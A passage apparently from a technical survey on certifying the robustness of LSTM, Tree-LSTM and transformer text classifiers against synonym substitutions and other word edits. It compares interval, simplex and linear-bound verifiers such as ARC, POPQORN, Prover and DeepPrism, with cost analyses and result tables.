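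[0, 17] is the smallest interval that contains every final state, because 0 and 17 are both real final states. Xie and Alanwar prove a general version of this for recurrences of the form h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t with a single number as the state. If a_t and u_t range independently over intervals, the interval recurrence gives exactly the set of reachable states at every step. For the adding network, [0, 17] is therefore the exact range for continuous inputs. The analysis loses precision when it replaces the two values 0 and a_t with their hull, which includes everything between them.

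The output layer then adds a second error. For T = 11, the network's maximum output on [0, 17] is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the three ReLU terms separately, by [0, 7], [0, 6] and [0, 5], and combines them into [−12, 12]. The upper bound is 12 times the true maximum over the box because the rules treat the three terms as independent, although all three depend on the same h.

Limiting the number of changes lets the verifier certify more targets. If at most two positions may change, ARC keeps separate boxes for zero, one and two changes, which end as [0, 0], [2, 7] and [5, 12]. Their join is [0, 12], so the verifier now certifies every target from 13 upwards. It still cannot certify 11, even though no two of the numbers add up to 11.

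When interval analysis abstains on one network, it can still certify another that performs the same classification task. For T = 11, a network that returns "miss" for every input gives the same answers on all 16 variants, and intervals certify it immediately. But knowing that this replacement is correct requires solving the subset sum problem. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) cites a proof that translating arbitrary networks into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard, and adds the first proofs of key limits on what interval analysis can verify. Training a network for interval verification from the start avoids the translation, because the aim is then to find an accurate network with tight bounds rather than to prove something about a given one.

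### Bidirectional models

For a bidirectional LSTM, ARC runs a second time with the sentence and the rules reversed, as the exact method does. The 20-word example then takes 192 interval evaluations instead of 96.

The verifier then places the two final boxes side by side and passes them to the output layer. The combined box covers every pairing of forward and backward states, so ARC doesn't have to match them as an exact check would. Some of these pairings are impossible, such as the forward state for "to the film" with the backward state for "to the movies", and including them makes the bound looser.

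### Attention over all the states

Some LSTMs use more than the final state. The bidirectional model that Jia and colleagues trained on film reviews averages the states from all positions, and others use attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the states. The verifier then needs a box for every position of the edited string.

Joining all the boxes Ĥ(i, j, S) with the same i is not enough, because they leave out the states in the middle of a replacement, such as a half-finished swap. The verifier has to keep those states too. For given j and S, the output position can then take as many values as the longest replacement has symbols, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly multiply their bound by max t_k:

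O(L × max t_k × n × ∏δ_k) cell evaluations,

where δ_k should again be δ_k + 1. For synonyms max t_k is 1 and nothing changes, while for swaps and duplications it is 2. The additional work consists mainly of storing and joining boxes, since the cell has to run through every symbol of a replacement anyway.

The equations printed for this case need two corrections. The number of symbols taken from a replacement starts at 1, which leaves out deletions, so the resulting boxes could miss real states. The equations also continue from half-finished replacements, which adds strings that no variant contains. With the swap rule, for instance, they would produce "the movie" from "to the movie". A verifier avoids both problems if it computes the original boxes as before and only records the states inside a replacement as the cell passes through them.

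The attention weights need a further rule. The softmax function computes them by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so they are positive and add up to 1. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds, and Jia and colleagues use this to bound each weight separately. With two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but the interval rules give [0.54, 1.46] because they allow both weights to be high or low together.

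### Causal transformers with one layer

For a causal transformer, a verifier could store a box for the key and value vectors of every earlier word. This would multiply the memory by the length of the sentence, and Zhang shows that it would also include sentences with more changes than the budget allows. For example, if the words A and B have one synonym each, a and b, and exactly one change is allowed, the possible sentences are "a B" and "A b". The smallest box that contains both lists of key vectors also contains the list for "a b", which has two changes. Keeping an exact record of the last k transformations would prevent some of these mixtures but multiply the running time by about L^(k−1).

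*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* avoids the stored lists by computing attention as a running average. Let s_i be the attention score of word i and v_i its value vector. The computation carries two quantities along the sentence, the average f so far and the logarithm g of the sum of the exponentials so far:

f_i = f_{i−1} + (v_i − f_{i−1}) × σ(s_i − g_{i−1})

g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i)),

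where σ is the sigmoid function, and the first word gives f_1 = v_1 and g_1 = s_1. After the last word, f is exactly the output of the attention layer. The pair (f, g) has a fixed size and depends only on the previous pair and the current word, so it can take the place of the LSTM state in ARC's equations.

The labels i and j also determine which position vector to add to each word. A transformer adds a position vector to every word vector, and a deletion moves all later words forward by one position. Since every box has both labels, the verifier can add the vector for position i to the vector of the j-th original word. The method loses some speed because it processes the words one after another, whereas ordinary attention processes them all at once with matrix multiplications.

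## Tree-structured models: why the product is squared

An LSTM step adds one word to the state, while a tree cell combines the states of two phrases, either of which may already contain several changes. If a sentence may have two synonym substitutions, both can be in the left phrase, both in the right, or one in each. ARC has a different pair of boxes for each case and evaluates the cell once per pair. Because it must consider every way to divide the budgets between the two phrases, its bound on computation for trees contains the square of the product of the budgets.

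### The merge equation

Each node of a parse tree covers a fixed stretch of the original sentence, so the node can replace the position labels i and j that ARC uses for chains. Let H(v, S) be the set of states that node v can have when the words below it contain exactly the changes in the sub-budget S. For an inner node v with children v_1 and v_2, Zhang and colleagues give the equation

H(v, S) = ⋃_{S′ ≤ S} { treecell(h, g) : h in H(v_1, S′), g in H(v_2, S − S′) }.

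Here S′ is the part of S that goes to the left child, and S − S′ goes to the right child. The union runs over every S′ that uses no transformation more often than S does. For a given S′, the changes on one side do not restrict those on the other, so every pair (h, g) comes from a real variant. The interval version uses boxes and joins, as it does for chains.

If S uses transformation T_k exactly c_k times, the left child can receive anything from 0 to c_k of those uses, so there are ∏(c_k + 1) ways to split S. ARC needs a box for every sub-budget, with each c_k between 0 and δ_k. For one transformation, the splits add up to

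1 + 2 + ⋯ + (δ + 1) = (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2,

and for several the sums multiply. Each inner node therefore takes at most

∏ (δ_k + 1)(δ_k + 2)/2 merges,

where a merge is one evaluation of the tree cell on two child boxes. Zhang and colleagues state the total as O(size × (∏δ_k)²) cell evaluations, where "size" is the size of the tree. The two expressions compare as follows:

| Budgets | Sub-budgets | Merges per inner node | (∏δ_k)² |
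|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 9 | 36 | 16 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 27 | 216 | 64 |
| 5 and 5 | 36 | 441 | 625 |

For a single rule, the printed square is smaller than the exact count for budgets up to 3 and larger from 4 onwards. The exact count is never more than three times the square, so the bound is correct up to a constant for a fixed number of rules. But with n rules that each have a budget of 1, the exact count is 3^n while the printed expression stays at 1, because it omits the same +1 as the chain bound.

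The chain bound also has a factor for the number of rules, because the verifier tries each rule in turn at every word. The tree bound doesn't have this factor, because rules change single words at the leaves and an inner node only combines the results.

### Four words by hand

For example, the sentence "bad jokes ruin films" consists of the phrases "bad jokes" and "ruin films". If up to two words can be replaced with synonyms, each leaf has two boxes, one for the original word and one for the hull of its synonyms, so the four words take 8 evaluations. A leaf has no box for two changes because replacements can't overlap.

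The table lists the splits at each inner node, with the changes on the left side first:

| Node | No change | One change | Two changes | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad jokes | 0+0 | 0+1, 1+0 | 1+1 | 4 |
| ruin films | 0+0 | 0+1, 1+0 | 1+1 | 4 |
| whole sentence | 0+0 | 0+1, 1+0 | 0+2, 1+1, 2+0 | 6 |

That makes 14 merges and 22 interval evaluations in total. Only the root needs all six splits, because a single word cannot undergo two changes.

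If each word has 8 synonyms, the sentence has 417 variants. Running the Tree-LSTM on all of them from scratch takes 417 × 7 = 2,919 evaluations, because each variant has seven nodes. Storing the states of subtrees reduces this to 615. For example, "bad jokes" has only 81 forms, and the verifier can reuse the state of each with many forms of "ruin films". The root still takes one evaluation per variant, as the final state does in a chain with shared prefixes.

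An ordinary LSTM needs 16 interval evaluations for the same four words. Each step adds one word, which is either unchanged or changed once, so there are at most two ways to reach each number of changes. With one substitution rule, a step therefore takes at most 2δ + 1 evaluations, while a tree node whose children are both large takes (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2. The two counts are 5 and 6 for δ = 2, 11 and 21 for δ = 5, and 21 and 66 for δ = 10.

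### Editing a tree

Zhang and colleagues give equations for three transformations of trees.

A substitution replaces the word at a leaf and leaves the shape of the tree unchanged.

A duplication turns the leaf into a subtree with two children, each containing the word. If h is the state of the original leaf, the subtree's state is treecell(h, h). Computing it takes one extra evaluation, since h is already available.

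When a deletion removes a leaf, the leaf's sibling takes the place of their parent. In "the movie", deleting "the" leaves the node with the state of "movie", so the verifier copies that state without evaluating the cell.

With the same budget of one deletion and one substitution, "to the movie" takes 10 interval evaluations when "the movie" is a phrase inside it, three more than for the chain. The leaves take four evaluations, one for each original word and one for the hull of the two synonyms. The node for "the movie" takes two, merging "the" once with "movie" and once with the hull. Its other two boxes, which cover a deletion, are copies and need no evaluation. The root takes four, combining "to" with each of the node's four boxes. To cover the deletion of "to", the root also joins in copies of the boxes for "the movie" and its substituted form.

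Deletion needs further equations when it can remove a whole phrase. Suppose a tree groups "to the" as a phrase next to "movie", and both stop words may disappear. After both deletions, nothing is left on the left side, so there is no state to merge. The merge equation alone would omit the variant "movie", and a verifier that relied on it would be unsound. Zhang and colleagues call a subtree deletable if it consists only of stop words and its size is within the deletion budget. If v_1 is deletable, they add the states

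H(v_2, S − deletions of all the words under v_1)

to H(v, S), and they do the same with the children exchanged if v_2 is deletable. These extra terms are copies, so they add joins but no cell evaluations. The size in this condition has to be the number of words. A two-word phrase has three nodes, and counting all of them would wrongly require a budget of 3 to delete it.

The three transformations don't include swapping neighbouring words, which is easy to describe for a chain. Neighbouring words in a sentence can belong to different phrases. In "bad jokes ruin films", "jokes" and "ruin" are next to each other, but the only subtree that contains both is the whole tree.

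A certificate for a Tree-LSTM covers the edited trees that these rules produce. A parser run on the edited sentence may group the words differently, and the certificate does not apply to that new tree.

### Small subtrees cannot use the whole budget

The squared bound assumes that both children of every inner node can use the full budget. But most nodes in a parse tree are near the leaves, and a three-word phrase can't contain five changed words. The equations already assign empty sets to impossible sub-budgets, so a program can avoid the extra merges by skipping those sets. The following calculation shows that for one substitution rule this reduces the bound from size × δ² to size × δ, which is stronger than the bound Zhang and colleagues claim for ARC.

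Let the sentence have L words, with δ at most L. Consider a node whose left and right subtrees contain a and b words. A split (i, j) puts i changes on the left and j on the right, so i ≤ a, j ≤ b and i + j ≤ δ.

1. Suppose that i and j are both at least 1. Match this split with two words: the i-th word from the right-hand end of the left subtree, and the j-th word from the left-hand end of the right subtree. In the sentence, these words are i + j − 1 positions apart, which is at most δ − 1.
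2. The node is the lowest one above both words, so the two words determine the node and also i and j. Two different splits can't have the same pair of words. Conversely, any two words at most δ − 1 positions apart come from such a split.
3. The number of these splits in the whole tree is therefore the number of such pairs of words, (L − 1) + (L − 2) + ⋯ + (L − δ + 1). This is less than δL.
4. In the remaining splits, at least one side has no changes. There are 1 + min(a, δ) + min(b, δ) of them at each node, which is at most 2δ + 1.

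With L − 1 inner nodes, the total is below δL + (2δ + 1)L, so it grows like L × δ. A leaf can contain only one change, and using this in step 4 gives the sharper bound

merges ≤ (2δ + 1)L − (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2.

The leading term is the same as in the chain count, L(2δ + 1) − δ². For δ = 2 the bound is exact for every shape of tree, because every phrase of two or more words can use the whole budget. A 20-word sentence then takes 94 merges and 40 evaluations at the leaves, for a total of 134, compared with 96 for a chain.

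Researchers have used the same idea for other problems that involve dividing a limited quantity between the branches of a tree. *Fast Algorithms for Constructing Maximum Entropy Summary Trees* (2014) proves a general version. If we multiply the sizes of the two parts at each merge, counting any size above K as K, the products add up to at most 2Kn for a tree with n nodes. The proof shows by induction that a subtree with n nodes contributes at most n² when n ≤ K, and at most 2Kn − K² when n > K. *Sum-of-Max Partition under a Knapsack Constraint* (2022) proves the same kind of lemma for binary trees and suggests that pioneers in the field had probably already found it.

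In several of these cases, a more careful count was enough to improve the bound. *An O(pn2) algorithm for the p-median and related problems on tree graphs* (1996) improved the bound this way for a method that works from the leaves to the root. Cartis and Thompson (2013), in *An exact tree projection algorithm for wavelets*, limited each table to the size of its subtree and proved a bound of order Nk for choosing k of N coefficients in a regular tree. An earlier algorithm for a closely related problem had a bound of order N². But limiting the tables doesn't always lead to the best bound. *The application of the in-tree knapsack problem to routing prefix caches* also skips impossible splits, but the bound it derives is only the smaller of nC² and n² for n nodes and a cache of size C.

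With several rules, the saving is still about one factor of δ. If there are two substitution rules with a budget of δ each, and the smaller of two subtrees has b words, the number of sub-budgets that subtree can use grows like b² until b reaches 2δ. Each of these can be paired with at most (δ + 1)² sub-budgets on the other side. The 2014 lemma with K = 2δ, applied to words instead of nodes, bounds the sum of the b² terms by 4δL. The total is therefore of order L × δ³, compared with L × δ⁴ from the squared bound.

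For a perfectly balanced tree of 32 words, the exact numbers of interval evaluations, including those at the leaves, are:

| Substitution budgets | Tree, full budget at every node | Tree, possible splits only | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 218 | 156 |
| 5 | 715 | 339 | 327 |
| 10 | 2,110 | 486 | 572 |
| 2 and 2 | 1,212 | 700 | 636 |
| 5 and 5 | 13,767 | 2,611 | 2,622 |

A verifier that skips impossible splits needs about as many evaluations for this tree as for a chain, even with budgets of 5 and 5. The squared product is correct for a single large node, but a sentence of ordinary length has few large nodes. In the balanced tree, only the root and its two children have at least eight words on each side.

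### Certified accuracy of Tree-LSTMs

Zhang and colleagues trained Tree-LSTMs on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film reviews with parse trees and five labels for how positive or negative they are. They trained the models against ARC's loss bound and obtained these percentages:

| Permitted changes | Ordinary accuracy | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
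| 2 stop-word deletions, 2 synonyms | 46.4 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | 46.1 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 17.1 |
| 2 stop-word deletions, 2 duplications | 46.5 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

ARC's training made the models more robust. Exhaustive accuracy was on average 14.0 points higher than after normal training, and 6.7 points higher than after training on examples from the HotFlip attack. Ordinary accuracy fell by about four points from 50.3%. For models trained without ARC, the verifier certified at most 4.1% of the sentences, and none for the two sets of changes that included duplications.

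Even after this training, ARC certified about 74% of the robust sentences in the first row and only 45% and 48% in the other two. Certified accuracy was 11.0, 20.5 and 20.8 points below exhaustive accuracy. For LSTMs, the gap was about five points in all three cases (using Zhang's later correction, which left the tree results unchanged).

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the tree structure, because the Tree-LSTMs also had more labels. A proof had to show that the right label's score stayed above one other score for the LSTMs and above four others for the Tree-LSTMs. A model can label every variant of a sentence correctly while the right label's score is only slightly above a neighbouring label's, such as "positive" over "very positive", and then even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof.

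Zhang and colleagues also put much less weight on the certified loss when training Tree-LSTMs. They tuned its maximum weight between 0.05 and 0.10 for Tree-LSTMs and between 0.5 and 1.0 for LSTMs, and don't explain the difference. Training with a tenth of the weight on the interval bounds does less to tighten them, so part of the wider gap may come from this choice rather than from the merge equation.

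The tree cell itself may widen the intervals more. It computes the new memory as

c_v = (input gate) ⊙ u_v + (left forget gate) ⊙ c_left + (right forget gate) ⊙ c_right,

so it can add uncertainty from two memories, while an LSTM step carries over only one. If both child memories have intervals of width 1 and both forget gates are exactly 0.9, the two carried-over terms together have a width of 1.8. With only one uncertain memory, the width is 0.9. This happens only when both sides contain changes, because the box for an unchanged phrase is a single point. A balanced tree also has fewer steps between a changed word and the output, five for 32 words, whereas a change to the first word of a chain passes through all 32. It is therefore unclear whether trees should give looser bounds overall.

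Duplications seem to cause a separate problem for Tree-LSTMs. The gap nearly doubles when the rules allow them, even though all three Tree-LSTM experiments used five labels and the same low range of weights. For LSTMs, the gap hardly changes. One possible reason is that a duplicated word in a tree gets its state from the merging part of the cell, whereas the original word gets its state directly from its word vector. These states may be far apart, and the verifier has to join boxes that depend on them further up the tree. Duplications create more of these joins than deletions do, because any word may be duplicated but only a few stop words may be deleted.

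## What one evaluation costs: choices of abstraction

Each interval evaluation counted so far propagates a lower and an upper bound for every number through the cell. A verifier can instead bound each number with linear functions of the input, which takes far more computation per step but often gives tighter bounds. Two methods that each process the same 20 words once can therefore differ in running time by a factor of thousands, and the slower one is not always more precise.

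### Three ways to treat a budget of substitutions

Suppose at most δ words of a sentence may be replaced with synonyms. ARC keeps a separate box of states for each possible number of replacements. Three other methods process the sentence only once and differ in how they handle the limit δ.

Jia and colleagues ignore the limit on substitutions and use one box per word, so a certificate holds for any number of substitutions. However, the model must then withstand all of them at once, even if the specification allows only one. Zhang and colleagues compared bidirectional LSTMs trained this way on IMDB reviews with LSTMs trained using ARC for one or two substitutions. The model trained for unlimited substitutions had an ordinary accuracy of 76.8%, while the ARC models reached 87.7% for one substitution and 86.3% for two. Using ARC to check both kinds of model for up to two substitutions, they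 certified 64.8% of the reviews for the model trained without a limit and 71.0% for the ARC model.

Huang and colleagues rejected the plain box for this reason: it contains sentences in which every word has changed. They join all the word vectors of the sentence into one long vector x, and write p_m for the vector of the m-th sentence with a single substitution. For δ = 1, they take the convex hull of x and all the p_m, i.e. the set of all their weighted averages. This shape is a simplex, a triangle or pyramid with more corners. For larger budgets they enlarge it around x and use the corners

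q_m = x + δ(p_m − x).

The enlarged simplex contains the vector of every permitted sentence. A sentence with j ≤ δ substitutions has the vector x plus the j separate changes p_m − x. This equals a weighted average with weight 1/δ on each of the j matching corners and 1 − j/δ on x. The verifier sends each corner through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value of every neuron, and propagates these ranges through the remaining layers as ordinary intervals.

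The method suits the convolutional networks in that paper, whose first layer can take in the whole sentence. The simplex is a poor choice for a recurrent cell, which reads one position at a time. At a single position, the simplex extends δ times as far from the original word as the synonyms do, so the box around it can be up to δ times as wide as the one Jia and colleagues would use.

The third method uses the budget at the end. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, carry linear bounds through the network until the output is bounded by a linear function of the word vectors. For an upper bound on the loss, this has the form

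L(z, y) ≤ b + w_1·e(z_1) + ⋯ + w_L·e(z_L),

where e(z_i) is the vector of the i-th word and the verifier has computed b and the coefficients w_i. The remaining task is to find the δ substitutions that make the right-hand side largest. Let G(i, j) be its largest value over the first i words when exactly j of them have changed. Then G(0, 0) = b, and

G(i, j) = max{ G(i−1, j) + w_i·e(x_i), G(i−1, j−1) + max_s w_i·e(s) },

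where s runs over the synonyms of x_i and impossible cases drop out. The word either stays or changes to its most damaging synonym. The bound on the loss is the largest G(L, j) for j from 0 to δ. (Xu and colleagues print the version for lower bounds, with minima in place of the maxima.)

Take the sentence "slow dull film" with b = −1.0 and these contributions w_i·e:

| Word | Unchanged | Worst synonym | Increase |
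|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| film | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The recursion fills in the following values:

| Words read | 0 changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | – |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

For instance, the entry −0.1 is the larger of −0.2 − 0.1 (both changes are already used and "film" stays) and −0.4 + 0.3 (one change is left for "film"). The bound is negative for up to two substitutions, so the verifier certifies the sentence for δ = 2 but not for δ = 3. This takes one product w_i·e(s) per synonym and about L × δ additions, with no cell evaluations. Because the contributions add up, sorting the increases and adding the δ largest positive ones to −0.8 would give the same answer.

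The same numbers also allow a comparison of the three methods. Let the whole model be this linear function, and let each word be a single number, so that a box around a word and its synonyms is just an interval. The upper bounds on the loss are then:

| Budget | One box per word | Enlarged simplex | Worst δ substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

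The last column is exact. The boxes give the bound for three changes whatever the budget δ is. The simplex is exact for one change, but for larger budgets it multiplies the largest increase by δ, as if "film" could change more than once. At δ = 3, its bound is looser than the boxes' bound.

In a real network, the rest of the model adds its own errors. Zhang and colleagues quote results for Huang and colleagues' convolutional network on SST2 with up to three synonyms. The simplex method certified 44.5% of the sentences, while exhaustive checking showed that 76.5% were robust. For an LSTM trained with ARC, the two figures were 73.3% and 77.9%. The two cases differ in network and training as well as abstraction, so the convolutional network's wider gap is not due to the simplex alone.

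### Is the dynamic programme a special case of ARC?

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues equate each entry G(i, j) with ARC's box for the first i words with exactly j substitutions. The two recursions do have the same shape, with the same labels i and j and the same two cases, in which a word either stays or changes.

Each entry in ARC's table is a box containing the possible LSTM states after i words, and computing it takes up to two interval evaluations of the cell. G(i, j) is a single number, part of a sum that the verifier can compute only after it has propagated linear bounds through the whole network. ARC's equations produce exactly the table above for one very simple model, a recurrent cell that starts from b and adds w_i·e(z_i) to its state at each word, provided that each symbol is the single number w_i·e(z_i). If the symbols are word vectors with many coordinates, ARC's hull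 contains points that match no synonym, and its bound may be larger.

ARC contains the recursion as a special case, but not the verifier built around it. The method of Xu and colleagues also works for transformers, to which ARC's equations do not apply directly. ARC handles deletions and duplications, which the dynamic programme does not. Neither method gives tighter bounds in every case. ARC uses the budget at every word but does not track how the numbers in the state are related. The linear method preserves some of those relationships, but its fastest version bounds the inner neurons with plain intervals and uses the budget only in the last step.

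The results of Xu and colleagues on SST2 show how much depends on the network and its training. The numbers are percentages of test sentences that are correct and certified, and the column for no changes gives ordinary accuracy:

| Model and training | Bounds | No change | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | intervals | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, normal | linear throughout | 84.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
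| Transformer, normal | intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, normal | linear throughout | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| LSTM, robust training | intervals | 81.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| LSTM, robust training | intervals, linear at the end | 81.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

The interval rows do not change with δ, as expected from boxes that ignore the budget. For the normally trained transformer, intervals certify almost nothing, while linear bounds certify 65.0% of the sentences for one change and 38.7% for six. Linear bounds certify nothing for the normally trained LSTM, probably because each word adds another set of gate products whose errors accumulate. After robust training, the choice of bounds hardly matters for the LSTM. Xu and colleagues report that linear bounds beat intervals here too, but across five random seeds, with training for six substitutions, the averages were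 76.6% and 76.2%, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

### Planes instead of boxes

Linear bounds help because they record how one number depends on another. Take again a forget gate g between 0.5 and 0.9 and an old memory c between −2 and 1. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of the product, [−1.8, 0.9]. A linear relaxation encloses the product between two planes. Since g − 0.5 and c + 2 are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives a lower plane. The product of g − 0.5 and 1 − c gives an upper one:

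0.5c − 2g + 1 ≤ g·c ≤ 0.5c + g − 0.5.

Suppose a later layer computes g·c − 0.5c. With intervals, the result lies in [−1.8, 0.9] − [−1, 0.5] = [−2.3, 1.9]. With the planes, the 0.5c terms cancel, which leaves a lower bound of 1 − 2g and an upper bound of g − 0.5. For g between 0.5 and 0.9, the result therefore lies in [−0.8, 0.4]. This is the exact range, and the range from intervals is 3.5 times as wide.

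An actual LSTM is harder to enclose because its gates are curved functions of their inputs. The products have the form σ(x)·y and σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid function. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the best planes for these surfaces have no closed formula, so a verifier has to search for them. Each hidden number requires three products at each word, so an LSTM with 100 hidden numbers computes 6,000 products for a 20-word sentence, and each product needs a lower and an upper plane.

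The search also needs to know the range of x and y before it starts, and this can take even more work than the planes. To find the range of a number at word t, a verifier expresses it through the numbers one step earlier, replaces those by their own planes, and continues back to the input. This is called backsubstitution. Each LSTM step has about 5d numbers whose range matters, where d is the hidden size: the inputs to the three gates and to the candidate, and the memory. Each needs a lower and an upper bound, and each bound takes t steps back. For L words, the total is about

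2 × 5d × (1 + 2 + ⋯ + L) = 5dL(L + 1)

backward passes through one cell. For d = 100 and L = 20 this is 210,000. ARC with up to three substitutions takes 131 interval evaluations, about as much work as 262 ordinary ones. A pass through the cell itself takes work proportional to d² when d is large, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the work by about eight with full backsubstitution and by four with intervals. Doubling the length multiplies it by four and by two.

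Cheaper mixtures exist. Xu and colleagues compare several and state the cost of each as a multiple of an ordinary pass through the network. The right-hand column applies their formulas to the same example, with two labels and word vectors of 300 numbers:

| Bounds | Multiple of an ordinary pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | a constant | about 2 |
| Intervals for inner neurons, linear for the output | number of outputs | a few |
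| Linear functions of the input, carried forward | number of input values that may change | 6,000 |
| Backsubstitution for every neuron | number of neurons to bound | 10,000 |

The table gives orders of magnitude and omits constants. The second row is the version that Xu and colleagues use for training. They reduce its computation further by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding one score per label, which matters for image datasets with hundreds of labels but little for reviews labelled positive or negative. For a small convolutional image network, one training epoch took 11.9 seconds normally, 22.2 seconds with intervals and 33.4 seconds with their linear bounds. Linear bounds are therefore slow only when the verifier computes them for every inner neuron.

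### ARC against POPQORN

*POPQORN* (2019) extended linear bounds to recurrent networks, including LSTMs, and requires them for every inner neuron. It searches for the bounding planes with gradient-based optimisation, which Ryou and colleagues say it performs twice for each LSTM neuron. It bounds the output when each input vector may move anywhere within a given distance of its original value.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on the first 100 sentences of SST2, with up to three synonym substitutions. They used a normally trained LSTM and one trained with ARC:

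| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per sentence | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |
| Certified, ARC-trained model | 67% | 22% |
| Certified, normal model | 5% | 28% |
| Crashed, ARC-trained model | – | 45% |
| Crashed, normal model | – | 1% |

At these speeds, ARC takes 17 seconds for the 100 sentences and POPQORN takes about 21 hours. Checking every variant would probably have been faster than POPQORN. With the synonym lists of Huang and colleagues, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants for three substitutions, and an LSTM can process that many short sentences in much less than the 12.7 minutes POPQORN takes per sentence.

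POPQORN also had to solve a harder problem than ARC. It cannot take a list of synonyms, so the researchers gave it a ball around each original word, with a radius equal to the distance to the farthest synonym. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences across all coordinates. The ball extends equally far in every direction, including those with no synonym, and using a ball for each word does not limit how many words may change.

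On the normal model, POPQORN certified more than five times as many sentences as ARC, even though it had to cover a larger set of inputs. That model had not been trained to keep the intervals narrow, and POPQORN's planes retained links between variables that ARC's boxes lost.

The result for the ARC-trained model is less clear than it looks from the two percentages, because POPQORN crashed on 45 of the 100 sentences. It certified 22 of the 55 it finished, or 40%. If it had also finished and certified the other 45, it would have reached 67%, the same as ARC. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ARC is more accurate on this model. That is true of the two programs as they ran, but the crashes make it unclear how much of the difference comes from the planes. It would not be surprising if intervals did well here, since training minimised the interval bound itself.

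### From POPQORN to DeepPrism

Later work kept the planes and sought better or faster ways to find them. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* reports that Cert-RNN (2021) used tangents to choose tighter lines around the sigmoid and tanh functions, treated the products case by case, and achieved better results than POPQORN.

Prover, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, replaced the gradient search with linear programming. To find a lower plane, it samples 100 points from the rectangle of possible x and y values and chooses the plane that lies below the surface at all of these points with the smallest total distance to it. This linear program has only three unknowns, the plane's two slopes and its height. The plane might cut through the surface between the sampled points, which would make the verifier unsound. Prover therefore computes exactly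 how far the plane rises above the surface at worst, by checking the corners and the points where the derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount.

The plane closest to each surface is not always the best one for the final proof, so Prover's more precise version computes five candidates per bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from triangular parts of it. All five, and any weighted average of them, are valid on the whole rectangle. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, for up to 100 rounds per wrong label, to raise the lower bound on the right label's lead. In a small example in the paper, this raised the bound from −0.11 to 0.01, which is enough for a proof. The true minimum lead is about 0.10. Prover could handle speech classifiers that POPQORN could not, and a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 hidden units each.

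DeepPrism, the verifier introduced in the *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism* paper of November 2025, changes what the linear program minimises. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a prism with slanted ends, whose volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this distance and a measure of surface area, which adds up how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. The weight on the distance is 0.674, chosen by trying values in steps of 0.001.

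DeepPrism's objective is a sum of one part for the upper plane and one for the lower, and no constraint involves both, so solving for them together must give the same planes as solving for each alone. The paper nevertheless presents the method as taking into account the relation between the two planes, which Prover ignores. DeepPrism differs from Prover in penalizing slope, which makes its planes a compromise between Prover's and interval bounds. With all the weight on the distance, it would look for the same planes as Prover, apart from sampling error. With almost all the weight on the surface area, the planes would be level, which would make them interval bounds.

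The compromise works well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which the LSTMs read as short sequences of frames. With every input value allowed to move by up to 0.012, the two verifiers certified these shares of 100 correctly classified images (the paper gives no unit for the times):

| Frames | Hidden size | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism | Time, Prover | Time, DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
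| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% | 5.46 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% | 2.70 | 3.03 |

DeepPrism takes between 12% and 22% longer in these rows. Its running time and the number of gate products both grow roughly in proportion to the number of frames, the hidden size and the number of layers. This suggests that fitting planes takes most of the time at this small scale, although the time for backsubstitution grows faster.

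The gains are smaller elsewhere. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with each coordinate of the word vectors allowed to move by up to 0.05, DeepPrism certified 84% and Prover 77%, in about the same time. At 0.09, DeepPrism certified 28% and Prover 27%. On a set of spoken commands, at the quietest noise level tested, DeepPrism certified 46% and Prover 44%, and DeepPrism was faster. All these tests use continuous regions around the input, so they do not show how either verifier would compare with ARC on lists of synonyms.

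DeepPrism can also combine several planes, as Prover does, and the paper varies the number of parts into which it divides the rectangle. These are the results for a two-layer network with 32 hidden numbers and four frames, with times in brackets:

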